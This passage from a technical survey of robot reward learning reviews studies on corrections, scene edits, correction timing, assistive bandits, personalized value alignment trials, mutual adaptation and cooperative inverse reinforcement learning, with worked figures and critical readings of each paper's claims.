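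Further simulations suggest that a robot should first request demonstrations, which were the most informative when it knew little, and later request comparisons, which were better for refining its estimate. Jeon and colleagues leave open how well real people provide each kind of feedback and how carefully they choose between them.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Some preferences are hard to express by pushing a robot. Someone who pulls the robot's arm away from a laptop also pulls it away from the cup next to the laptop, and perhaps lengthens the arm's path. A preference such as "keep the cup away from the laptop" may not concern the arm at all.

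*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) lets the person change the scene instead. The robot's motion replays unchanged in a virtual version of the room while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion's own features stay the same, only the moved objects can explain the improvement.

The method learns a new feature, which reweighting existing features cannot do. The person provides a *trace*, a sequence of situations that runs from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, such as from directly over the laptop to well clear of it. A neural network learns to output decreasing values along the trace. An earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), learned from traces made by moving the robot. Ngui and colleagues accept traces of either kind and also give the network each object's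 type and properties, such as whether it is open or fragile.

They compared FERL with two designs of their own. The *relational* design describes each object by its position relative to the robot's gripper, so the network gets the same input whether the laptop moves left or the gripper moves right. The *graph* design, which has two versions, also lets the network relate objects to one another.

In the simplest test, the robot had to learn not to pass over a laptop. All the designs learned this from robot traces, but only the relational one learned nearly the same feature from edits to the scene. In the second test, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. From robot traces, every design learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the edits moved the laptop away from the cup, the relational design identified the laptop as the object to avoid. The graph versions avoided too wide an area,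 and FERL could not link the feature to the laptop.

In the third test, the robot had to learn to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The test used robot traces, including extra ones with the closed cup to show that all positions were equally good. The graph versions did best, with almost no error for the closed cup. FERL had no information about the cup, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups.

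Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop, or would do it cleanly enough. Their method also does not yet determine how much weight to give the new feature. They suggest that edits that stop exactly where the motion becomes acceptable could reveal this weight by showing how much the preference matters.

### What the moment of stepping in reveals

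*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examines whether when a person corrects a robot, as well as how, carries information. It uses recordings of 120 people making 3,585 corrections while they supervised a robot arm placing blocks into matching coloured holes. Some of the arm's planned movements were aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset paths.

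Researchers often assume that people become exponentially more likely to intervene as the robot's path becomes less efficient. Wang and colleagues trained one network to predict interventions from efficiency alone and another to predict them from seven features of the motion, including whether the arm was heading straight for the goal. The second network predicted interventions better. So a robot that treats every intervention as a response to path length will misjudge some of them, though this result is not evidence against Boltzmann models whose reward includes more than efficiency.

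Timing also helped the robot work out where the person wanted the block to go. Combining it with the position and direction of the person's first movement gave a better estimate than either source alone, as long as the latest corrections were left out. When they were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than using movement alone. Timing didn't improve the estimate once the person had finished the correction, because people usually let go very close to the right hole.

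*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns the same kind of evidence into comparisons, like the pairs of video clips used to train a reward network. After the person steps in, the corrected movement counts as better than the one the robot had planned. Before that, there is no correction to compare with, so the method needs an assumption about how the person's opinion of the robot changed. One version assumes that it got worse at every step until the person intervened. Another assumes that it rose to a peak and then fell, and estimates where the peak was.

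Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from the same study to train a network to assign values that agreed with these comparisons. They then checked whether the values could identify the person's goal and predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The table gives results from the stage when they were choosing between versions. The goal error measures the mismatch between the estimated and target goals, with 0 for a perfect match.

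| Comparisons used for training | Goal error | Timing error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected against planned, whole movement | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Corrected against planned, moment by moment | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Steady decline before stepping in | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Rise, then decline, before stepping in | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The way people corrected the robot best predicted their goal, while the decline before a correction was the best guide to when they would make it. A model that used both signals did about as well on each task as the better of the two models that used only one. It also worked for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

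That last result is limited evidence that a robot can learn individual priorities, because everyone in the study had the same job, with the same correct holes, so there was little personal preference to learn. Training also used the true goals, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not have. Wang and Fitzgerald analysed recordings, so no robot has yet used these values to change what it does.

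When Wang and Fitzgerald replaced the network with a weighted sum of features, the goal error for moment-by-moment comparisons rose from 0.073 to 1.574. The corrections contained the information, but a weighted sum of those particular features could not represent it.

### A person who is still finding out

All these methods assume the person already knows what they want. Someone who has just moved to a new country may not know which of the local teas they like, so their first few requests are experiments. A robot that treats these requests as settled preferences will learn the wrong objective.

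*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a simple version of this problem. A *multi-armed bandit* is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown at the start. In each round, the person requests an option, and the robot provides either that option or another. The person then experiences the reward, but the robot sees only the requests. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with choosing the best option every time.

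A robot can easily help someone who knows what they like and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing. It provides whatever they have requested most often, and Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret stays finite however long the interaction lasts. The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose they quite like a familiar tea but would like a new one more. If the first few cups of the new tea happen to be poor, they go back to the familiar one. The robot follows the majority of their requests, and neither the person nor the robot chooses the new tea again.

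The robot can remedy this by doing some of the exploring. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often requests whatever has been best on average so far, the robot can bring the average regret per round down to zero. It provides every option repeatedly, at increasingly long intervals, and otherwise provides the one requested most often. In this model, exploring changes only what the person knows about the teas, although a real robot's exploring might also change which teas they like.

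A person who chooses well alone is not necessarily the easiest to help. Someone asking a robot for tea might repeat their request after a good cup and switch at random after a bad one. Alone, they would do badly because they never settle on the best tea. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last cup was good, so it can do all the learning for them. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this strategy had a regret of 3.5 with the robot's help, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

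The simulations also measured how much reward is lost when the robot misjudges the person. The table shows the total reward the robot added or removed over the 50 rounds.

| How the person actually chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes they already know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a good result, switch after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |

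Chan and colleagues tested five learning strategies. For four of them, a robot that assumed the person already knew their preferences led to worse results than no robot. Assuming the wrong kind of learner could also make results worse. The safest choice was a robot trained to help someone who mostly picks the best option so far, since it improved the results of all four strategies that left room for improvement. However, the people in these tests were simulated by short programs, and only their knowledge changed from round to round.

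In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study what a robot can learn just by watching such a person. They extend the problem to situations where an action affects what happens next. Their results depend on what the robot's designer assumes about the learner.

The weaker assumption is that the person's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The robot can then find out what the person likes best. If it simply assumes that their latest choice was the right one, its total loss will exceed theirs by at most 1 point when there is a single repeated choice and rewards lie between 0 and 1. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn how much the person likes anything else. Someone who always orders green tea might dislike every other tea or be indifferent between them all, and they would order the same way in either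 case.

The stronger assumption is that the person makes Boltzmann-type errors with a known β, while their own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. In that case, how often they choose each option reveals how much they like it:

reward of a − reward of b = ln(share of choices for a ÷ share for b) / β

If the person orders green tea twice as often as black, the robot rates green tea 0.69 points higher at β = 1, or 1.39 points higher at β = 0.5. The person's early experiments distort each tea's share of the orders, but the distortion shrinks as orders accumulate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the robot's average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns quickly enough. The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option at least once, and it is weak for options they rarely choose.

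If a person soon settles on green tea as their favourite and always orders it, a robot can easily serve them while it is in stock. When it runs out, a robot that has only seen them order green tea has no basis for choosing a substitute, and would do better to ask.

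## Whether to adopt the partner's priorities: the comparative trials

Engineers have mostly assumed that a team benefits when the robot adopts its partner's reward weights. Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Jessie Yang tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, using the game in which a robot advises a person searching a town.

### Forty sites in 25 minutes

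The participant plays a soldier who has 25 minutes to search 40 sites for gunmen. Before each site, a drone reports the probability of a threat, and the robot recommends either walking straight in or sending an armored robot first. The participant then decides. The armored robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy, so using it everywhere would take 10 of the 25 minutes. A participant who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. After each site, the participant sees whether there was a threat and rates their trust in the recommendations on a slider.

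Let w be the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on time. In a simulation of the task, Bhat and colleagues gave an injury and a deployment of the armored robot the same cost of 10 points before weighting. If the probability of a threat is p, walking in has an expected cost of 10wp, and sending the armored robot has a certain cost of 10(1 − w). Protection is therefore worth its cost when:

p > (1 − w) / w

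At w = 0.8, the armored robot is worth sending whenever the probability of a threat is above 25%. The threshold rises to 67% at w = 0.6 and 100% at w = 0.5, so a robot that weighs health and time equally will recommend walking in even when the drone reports a 90% chance of a gunman.

### How the robot models trust

The robot also estimates how much the person trusts it, because someone who distrusts its advice will often ignore it. Each success adds a fixed amount to a tally S, and each failure adds a fixed amount to a tally F. These amounts vary from person to person. The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the range from 0 to 1, with a mean of S / (S + F). If someone starts with S = 6 and F = 4, their average trust is 0.6. If successes add 1 and failures add 2, one success would raise the average to 0.64, while one failure would lower it to 0.5.

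Advice counts as a success if, given what was actually inside the site, it turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's own weights. For someone who weights health above time, advice to walk in succeeds at an empty site and fails at an occupied one. Advice to send the armored robot to an empty site always fails, however sensible it seemed beforehand, because it wasted 15 seconds.

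Some later evidence suggests that people judge robots by results. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust repeatedly during construction-style tasks and found that it rose quickly after a success and dropped sharply after a failure. Those failures were real errors, though, so the experiment does not show that people also blame a robot for a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

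The rule for accepting advice combines trust with the person's own judgement:

P(person follows the advice) = t + (1 − t) × q

Here t is the person's trust, and q is the Boltzmann model's probability that they would have chosen the recommended action without advice. With t = 0.6 and q = 0.3, they follow the advice 72% of the time.

This rule affects what the robot can learn about w. Suppose the robot recommends walking in, and a cautious person would do this without advice with probability 0.1 and a hurried one with probability 0.9. At t = 0.6, the hurried person is only 1.5 times as likely as the cautious one to follow the advice, because both may be trusting the robot, but the cautious person is nine times as likely to reject it. The robot therefore learns much more about people's priorities when they reject its advice than when they follow it.

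### The two experiments

Each participant played three missions, each with a different robot (the *non-learner*, the *non-adaptive learner* or the *adaptive learner*), in an order that varied between participants. The non-adaptive learner used the person's weights only to predict their trust and behaviour, while the adaptive learner adopted them as its own.

In the first experiment, which had 30 participants, the learning robots started with an informed prior. Bhat and colleagues made this prior by running the learning algorithm on data from an earlier study and averaging the results. The average leaned towards saving health. In the second experiment, which had 24 participants, the learning robots started with a uniform prior, in which every weight was equally likely.

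| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform prior (24 people)** | | | |
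| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the informed prior, the only significant difference was that people intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small changes in the adaptive robot's advice may have made it seem unpredictable. That is possible, but the result could also be due to chance, because they compared the robots on seven measures. If the measures were independent and the robots did not really differ, at least one measure would show a significant difference about 30% of the time.

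With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner did better on every measure except performance, where the differences were not significant. People trusted it more than the non-learner (p < 0.001) and the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.003), followed its advice more often, and found it less frustrating to work with.

*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller, earlier trial of the same three designs, in which 12 engineering students also trusted the adaptive robot most. The researchers were still collecting data at the time, so those 12 may be among the 24 in the later trial, and it is safer not to count the earlier trial as a separate replication.

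### The weights that changed between the experiments

Bhat and colleagues conclude that adapting to the individual helps only when the robot lacks a good prior about that person, but the results for the non-learner do not fit this explanation. The non-learner assumes that the person's weights are the same as its own, so it does not use a prior about them. Yet average trust in it was 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second, so something besides the learning algorithm's prior must have changed.

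The most likely explanation is that the robot's own fixed weights also changed. The paper on the two experiments does not report those weights, but related papers strongly suggest what they were. In the 12-person trial, Bhat and colleagues also used the uniform prior to set the weights of both non-adaptive robots, and they proposed a future comparison using weights based on data. In their simulation, the non-adaptive robot had w = 0.5, the mean of the uniform distribution. They explain the first experiment's results by noting that adaptation helps little when a robot's reward is already close to the person's. So the non-adaptive robots probably had weights that favored health in the first experiment and w = 0.5 in the second.

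A weight of 0.5 is a very poor choice in this game. If the trial used the same costs as the simulation, a robot with that weight would have recommended walking in at almost every site. Gunmen were waiting at 23 of the 40 sites, so anyone who always obeyed would have lost 115 points of health. The adaptive robot presumably gave similar advice at first, but it could learn from the first few refusals.

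The numbers fit this account. Between the experiments, the number of recommendations people followed fell by about eight for the non-learner and about seven for the non-adaptive learner, but hardly changed for the adaptive robot. However, the two experiments had different participants, who were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Each participant also interacted with all three robots, so a good adviser may have made the poor ones look worse.

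If the fixed weights did change, the second experiment compared adaptation with a badly chosen fixed objective, as did the trial of the robot arm that learned from pushes. The first experiment is the fairer test of a well-chosen fixed objective, and adaptation brought no measurable benefit in it. Average trust was 0.73 for a non-learning robot with good weights and 0.65 for an adaptive robot that started with no information. A developer who can collect data from the people who will use the robot therefore has good reason to start by collecting it.

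Adaptation is still useful in case the robot's own weights are wrong. In the second experiment, where those weights were poor, the non-adaptive and adaptive learners both estimated the person's weights and differed only in whether they adopted them. Estimating the weights without adopting them raised average trust only from 0.42 to 0.45, while adopting them raised it to 0.65.

Neither experiment included people with very different priorities. All the participants were University of Michigan students with an average age of about 22, and most people playing this game would probably care more about health than time. A single set of weights suited them well. In a group split between cautious and hurried people, average weights would suit hardly anyone, and adaptation might help even with an informed prior. To test this, researchers would need to recruit such a group and compare the adaptive robot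 with one that uses the best single set of fixed weights.

### When matching weights lowers trust

The simulation covered many more combinations of weights than a human trial could. Bhat and colleagues paired simulated people and robots at two levels of danger, with threats at 30% or 70% of sites. Mismatched weights reduced trust mainly at the higher level, because a reckless robot's advice usually turns out well when threats are rare.

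Simulated people who cared more about time than health trusted a robot with w fixed at 0.5 as much as an adaptive one. Both robots told them to walk in, which they preferred even if a gunman was there. With people who cared more about health, the fixed robot lost trust and the adaptive one kept it.

In one simulated case, perfectly matched weights also led to very low trust. When the person and the robot both have w = 0.95, the robot recommends protection at any site with a threat probability above about 5%. If only 30% of sites contain a threat, most of its precautions prove unnecessary, and the trust model counts each unnecessary precaution as a failure. Bhat and colleagues infer that a robot should perhaps not align itself completely with an extremely cautious person.

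That inference relies heavily on how the model counts failures. Someone with w = 0.95 loses 0.5 points for an unnecessary deployment, but walking in on a gunman loses them 9 points more than sending the armored robot would have. The model adds the same amount to its failure count in both cases. A real person that cautious might well forgive a wasted 15 seconds. The human trial did not test this, because its threat level was fixed at 23 sites out of 40. Until a trial does test it, a designer has little reason to make a robot less careful than its partner wants.

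### Trusting a robot and benefiting from it

The performance score combined the percentages of health and time left, using the weights that each participant had stated before the mission. Although the score reflected each person's own priorities, the adaptive robot did not improve it significantly. According to the University of Michigan's press release *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, team performance improved when the robot adapted. The scores do not support that claim, although people in the second experiment felt that they were performing better.

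Bhat and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that participants could decide well enough without the robot, because they could see the drone's report and the expected search times. Participants acted in much the same way whichever robot they had. The adaptive robot's advice matched what they were going to do anyway, which made the job feel easier but barely changed the outcome. Advice might matter more when the robot has information that the person cannot easily get.

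High trust is therefore weak evidence that a robot has the right objective, especially since trust also depends on other things. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), 24 people worked with either a robot that responded to them during the task or a control version. The responsive robot received trust scores about 16 points higher, but the experiment tested the style of interaction, not whose reward weights the robot used. In the construction-task experiment, a robot could regain some of the trust it had lost through an error by apologising with facial and audio expressions. An engineer who tunes a robot to earn high trust ratings may therefore improve how it interacts with people without improving its objective.

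### Robots that explain what they think you want

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, studied robots that told people what weights they were using, which Bhat's robots never did. In their game, a human commander guides three robot scouts across an unknown map of 400 tiles. The mission has four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the commander knows how much each goal counts. In each round, every scout proposes a move, which the commander accepts or rejects.

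The scouts start with a weight of 25% on each goal. When the commander accepts a proposal, they raise the weights of the goals it serves, allowing for the possibility that the commander chose that answer to teach them something. Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose whatever seemed best under their current estimate. A robot would normally learn fastest by asking about whatever it is least sure of, but such proposals can make it look incompetent and don't reveal what it currently believes. If all three scouts ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can see the mistake and correct it.

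Yuan and colleagues analysed data from 135 students in three groups of 45. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a brief reason for each, for example that the route was among the best for saving time. The third saw the reason and a fuller explanation that included what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

The researchers assigned the weights, so they could use a rank correlation to check how well the scouts had learned them. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It reached 0.2 with proposals alone, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones, though the difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. With four goals, a correlation of 0.5 means that the scouts put about three-quarters of the pairs of goals in the right order, compared with about 60%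 at 0.2. All the scouts used the same learning algorithm, so the improvement came from the commanders, who gave more useful answers when they knew why a scout had proposed something.

Commanders also had to estimate the scouts' current weights, and full explanations helped them most. Those who saw only proposals were no better at this by the end of the game than at the beginning, so they did not learn a robot's priorities from watching it act.

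Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the scouts understood some commanders much better than others. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination, so people had little reason to distrust them. All the scouts adopted the weights they had learned, so the experiment tests explanation, not adoption. One sentence of explanation roughly doubled the rank correlation without any change to the learning algorithm, which is the useful result for a designer.

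### Who should adapt to whom

So far, the robot has adapted to the person. But the person may prefer a worse way of doing the job because they don't know something the robot knows. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), use the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot's camera points forwards, so the team is more likely to succeed if the robot faces the door. The person doesn't know this and may try to turn the table the other way.

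The robot begins with the better strategy and uses the person's response to estimate their *adaptability*, the probability that they will switch to the robot's strategy after seeing it. Suppose it starts by considering the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely, for an average of 0.5. If the person insists on their own strategy once, the average falls to 0.25, and if they insist again it falls to 0.17. If they switch at the first opportunity, it rises to 0.75. The robot keeps to its strategy if the person seems willing to switch, and otherwise adopts the person's strategy.

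The model also includes a setting for how many past moves the person takes into account. In a 30-person pilot study, the researchers set this number to one. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping strategies, like two pedestrians who repeatedly step aside in the same direction. When people went back to their original strategy, the robot misread this as willingness to adapt. For the main experiment, the researchers set the number to three.

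That experiment had 69 online participants, all of whom initially preferred the worse strategy. They chose the table's movements by clicking buttons and watched the results on video. Each worked with one of three robots: the mutually adaptive one, a fixed robot that never gave in, or one that learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. With the mutually adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up using the better strategy, compared with 26% for the robot that learned their preference (p = 0.036). Everyone switched with the fixed robot, because the table would not move otherwise, but they found it less trustworthy than the mutually adaptive one, and one participant called it "stubborn".

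Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, applied the idea to a real robot arm that 51 people steered with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Only the robot's movements affect the bottles, so a robot rewarded only for the task could ignore the joystick. To prevent this, they added a penalty for disagreement. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step on which the person and robot clearly had different goals subtracted 0.32. About three such steps cancel the advantage of the better bottle, so the robot scores higher by giving in to someone who is likely to keep resisting.

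In the last of three attempts, 9 of the 16 people with the mutually adaptive robot chose the better bottle. With a robot that helped people reach whichever bottle they wanted, 15 of 17 chose the worse one every time. Trust did not differ significantly between these two robots, but people trusted the mutually adaptive robot more than one that always chose the better bottle.

The gain in performance is partly built into this experiment, because the researchers asked each person which bottle they wanted first and then gave the other bottle the higher score. The result, nine of 16, therefore measures how many people will follow a robot's lead, which is a benefit only if the robot knows better. In the table-carrying example it does, because where its camera points is a matter of fact. But a robot has no special knowledge of how much health someone would risk to save a minute. A robot can reasonably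 try to change its partner's route when it knows something about the route, and still take the weights from the partner.

If the robot is wrong about which strategy is better, the same calculation leads willing people to a worse result. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) had 43 participants do a repeated version of the table task, and found that those who trusted the robot more at the start, and had less confidence in themselves, were more likely to adopt its strategy. The robot gave no reasons for its movements, and some people in the earlier trial had made up their own, such as that it could not move backwards. A robot could instead explain the camera to its partner, as Yuan's scouts explained themselves, and let the partner judge.

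Giving in also affects what people do next. In the repeated task, people who had held out against the robot trusted it more after it gave in. Nikolaidis and colleagues had expected this trust to make them more willing to follow the robot later, but only 13% did. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to step aside. Of those who had insisted on their own strategy with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway. Several said they expected the robot to give in because they had seen it do so before.

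## Planning with a partner whose goal is hidden

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. When the robot plans, it takes into account that the person may act differently because the robot is watching.

### A game with one secret

A CIRL game starts with a random draw from the prior, which sets the state of the world and θ, the parameters of the person's reward. For the robot with the drink, θ is the weight w. The person sees θ and the robot doesn't, but both know the prior. At each step, they see the current state, act at the same time and then see what the other did. The next state depends on the current one and on both actions. Both players collect the same reward:

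reward = R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

The human and the robot try to maximize the expected discounted total reward. The robot can base its choices only on the states and actions it has seen, so it can't infer θ from the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the CIRL game with employment. An employee has their own interests, so economists look for incentives that align those interests with the employer's. The robot in a CIRL game has no interests of its own, so any misalignment comes from not knowing the person's reward. Because the two share that reward, the person already has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, and the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for either.

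Many researchers use "assistance game" to mean cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Dylan Hadfield-Menell uses the term more broadly, and told the podcast AXRP (2021) that CIRL formalises one class of assistance games. Inverse reward design is an example from that class, in which the person is the designer and their move is to write a reward function.

### All the robot needs to remember

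Planning for two teammates who know different things is usually far harder than planning for one, because each has to consider everything the other may have seen. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because the only private information is the reward parameter θ, which the person knows from the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players can see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "push if your w is 0.8, and keep your hands off if it is 0.2". The coordinator doesn't know θ, so the problem is a POMDP with θ as the hidden part. If the drink task has 100 states and 10 possible weights, the POMDP has 1,000 states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match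 the total reward of any pair of policies in the original game.

It follows that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, while the person's actions depend on those and on θ itself. The robot doesn't need to remember the history once it has updated its belief. If it is 55% sure its partner is cautious, it can act the same way in the same state whether it reached that figure after one push or after twenty contradictory ones.

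The reduction leaves two difficulties. First, the coordinator must choose from many possible rules for the person. With three actions and ten goals, there are 3^10 = 59,049 ways to assign an action to each goal. Second, the optimal pair of strategies works only if the players agreed on it before the person learned θ. An engineer can program the robot's half of the agreement but not the person's, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement is infeasible in practice.

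### Paperclips and staples

Their main example shows why a person would want to teach. A person and a robot make office supplies, and θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, says how much the person values paperclips relative to staples:

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends.

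The robot learns nothing more after it sees the person's choice, so its best policy is to treat the mean of its belief as the true θ. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. If the robot sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, so it acts as if θ were 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 points, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

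A person who ignores the robot and just maximises the value of their own two items will make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. They might make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie. A robot that expects this will make 90 more staples if it sees two staples, and 50 of each item if it sees one of each.

That robot gives the person a reason to stop ignoring it. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the person very slightly prefers staples.

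| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. Making one of each is better when 51 exceeds 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stops being better when θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.554. In the optimal pair, the person therefore makes one of each when θ is between these two values.

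In this game, ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a person who demonstrates as if alone, but a person whose robot uses IRL can do better by demonstrating differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this on purpose. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might show it where the spare coffee is, even though that is a slow way to get a cup.

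The gain from teaching is small in this example. Averaged over all values of θ, a person who ignores the robot and a robot that uses IRL score 69 points together, while the optimal pair scores about 69.3. Teaching changes the person's choice for only 11% of preferences. Too much teaching can also lower the score. A person who makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 averages only 68.1, because they ask for a compromise when they have a clear favourite.

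### A demonstrator who shows the robot around

Teaching can matter more when the robot has several things to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation game in which a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid for the first half. In the second half, the robot steered itself from a random starting position. The reward at each position was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each based on the distance to a point on the map, and the robot learned the weights by maximum-entropy IRL.

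One demonstrator collected as much reward as it could. The other, the instructive one, chose the path with the highest value of:

reward along the path − η × (mismatch in features)²

The mismatch is the difference between the path's feature totals and the average totals the robot would expect from someone with the true weights. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to be understood. On a map with two good areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both. The reward collector went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map.

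Across 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, the robot earned more of the available reward after an instructive demonstration and estimated the reward more accurately (p < 0.0001 on every measure). But both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one was designed around the robot's learning method. The experiment shows what a teacher could gain by knowing how the robot learns, which a real person would have to guess.

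A follow-up varied how close to optimal the robot expected the demonstrator to be, which β controls in the Boltzmann model. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. At either extreme, so many sets of weights predict the same behaviour that the demonstrator can't show which set is right.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

The office-supply and navigation games both have a learning phase followed by an acting phase, as most reward learning does. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) argue that this separation has a drawback. A robot with a single policy for learning and acting can limit its questions to those that affect what it is about to do, and can plan around answers it expects to get later.

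The robot that fetches drinks illustrates both advantages. Suppose the long corridor is closed for cleaning, leaving only one route, so the owner's w makes no difference today. A robot that must estimate w accurately during a learning phase will still ask about it, while a robot that plans for reward won't, because the answer couldn't improve what it does.

As an example of planning around later answers, suppose the owner wants coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4. The robot earns 1 point for making the right drink and loses 0.1 for asking. The owner will be on the phone for another five minutes, and interrupting would lose 0.5 points. Making either drink takes ten minutes, and the first five are spent boiling water. Each minute of waiting loses 0.02 points.

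| Plan | Minutes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt, then make the drink | 10 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Guess coffee | 10 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Wait for the call to end, ask, then make the drink | 15 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Boil the water, ask after the call, then finish the drink | 10 | 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

The best plan starts work before the robot knows the goal, which a robot that learns first and acts later can't do.

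In principle, a robot that can mix learning and acting in any order can do at least as well as one that learns first and acts later, given the same model of the person, because learning first is one of the policies open to it. In practice, finding the best combined policy is much harder than fitting a reward and then optimising it. A separate learning phase also lets an engineer inspect the reward function before the robot does anything. Where the robot has nothing useful to do until it gets an answer, separating the two phases does little harm.

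Questions also take effort to answer, and some take more than others, which a flat penalty of 0.1 doesn't reflect. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the assistant decides what to propose partly by considering how hard a proposal is for the user to evaluate.

### Signals and slips of the hand

A *pedagogic* person chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A *literal* robot interprets every action as if the person were working alone, as ordinary IRL does. A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person may have chosen the action to tell it something. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) proposed solving CIRL games with a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot, an approach based on research into how humans teach each other.

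Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which a literal robot gets stuck. A person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

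Suppose the person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational person working alone would always do this for the wide shape, and would do it half the time for the tall one. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is b, Bayes' rule gives:

new belief in the wide shape = b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

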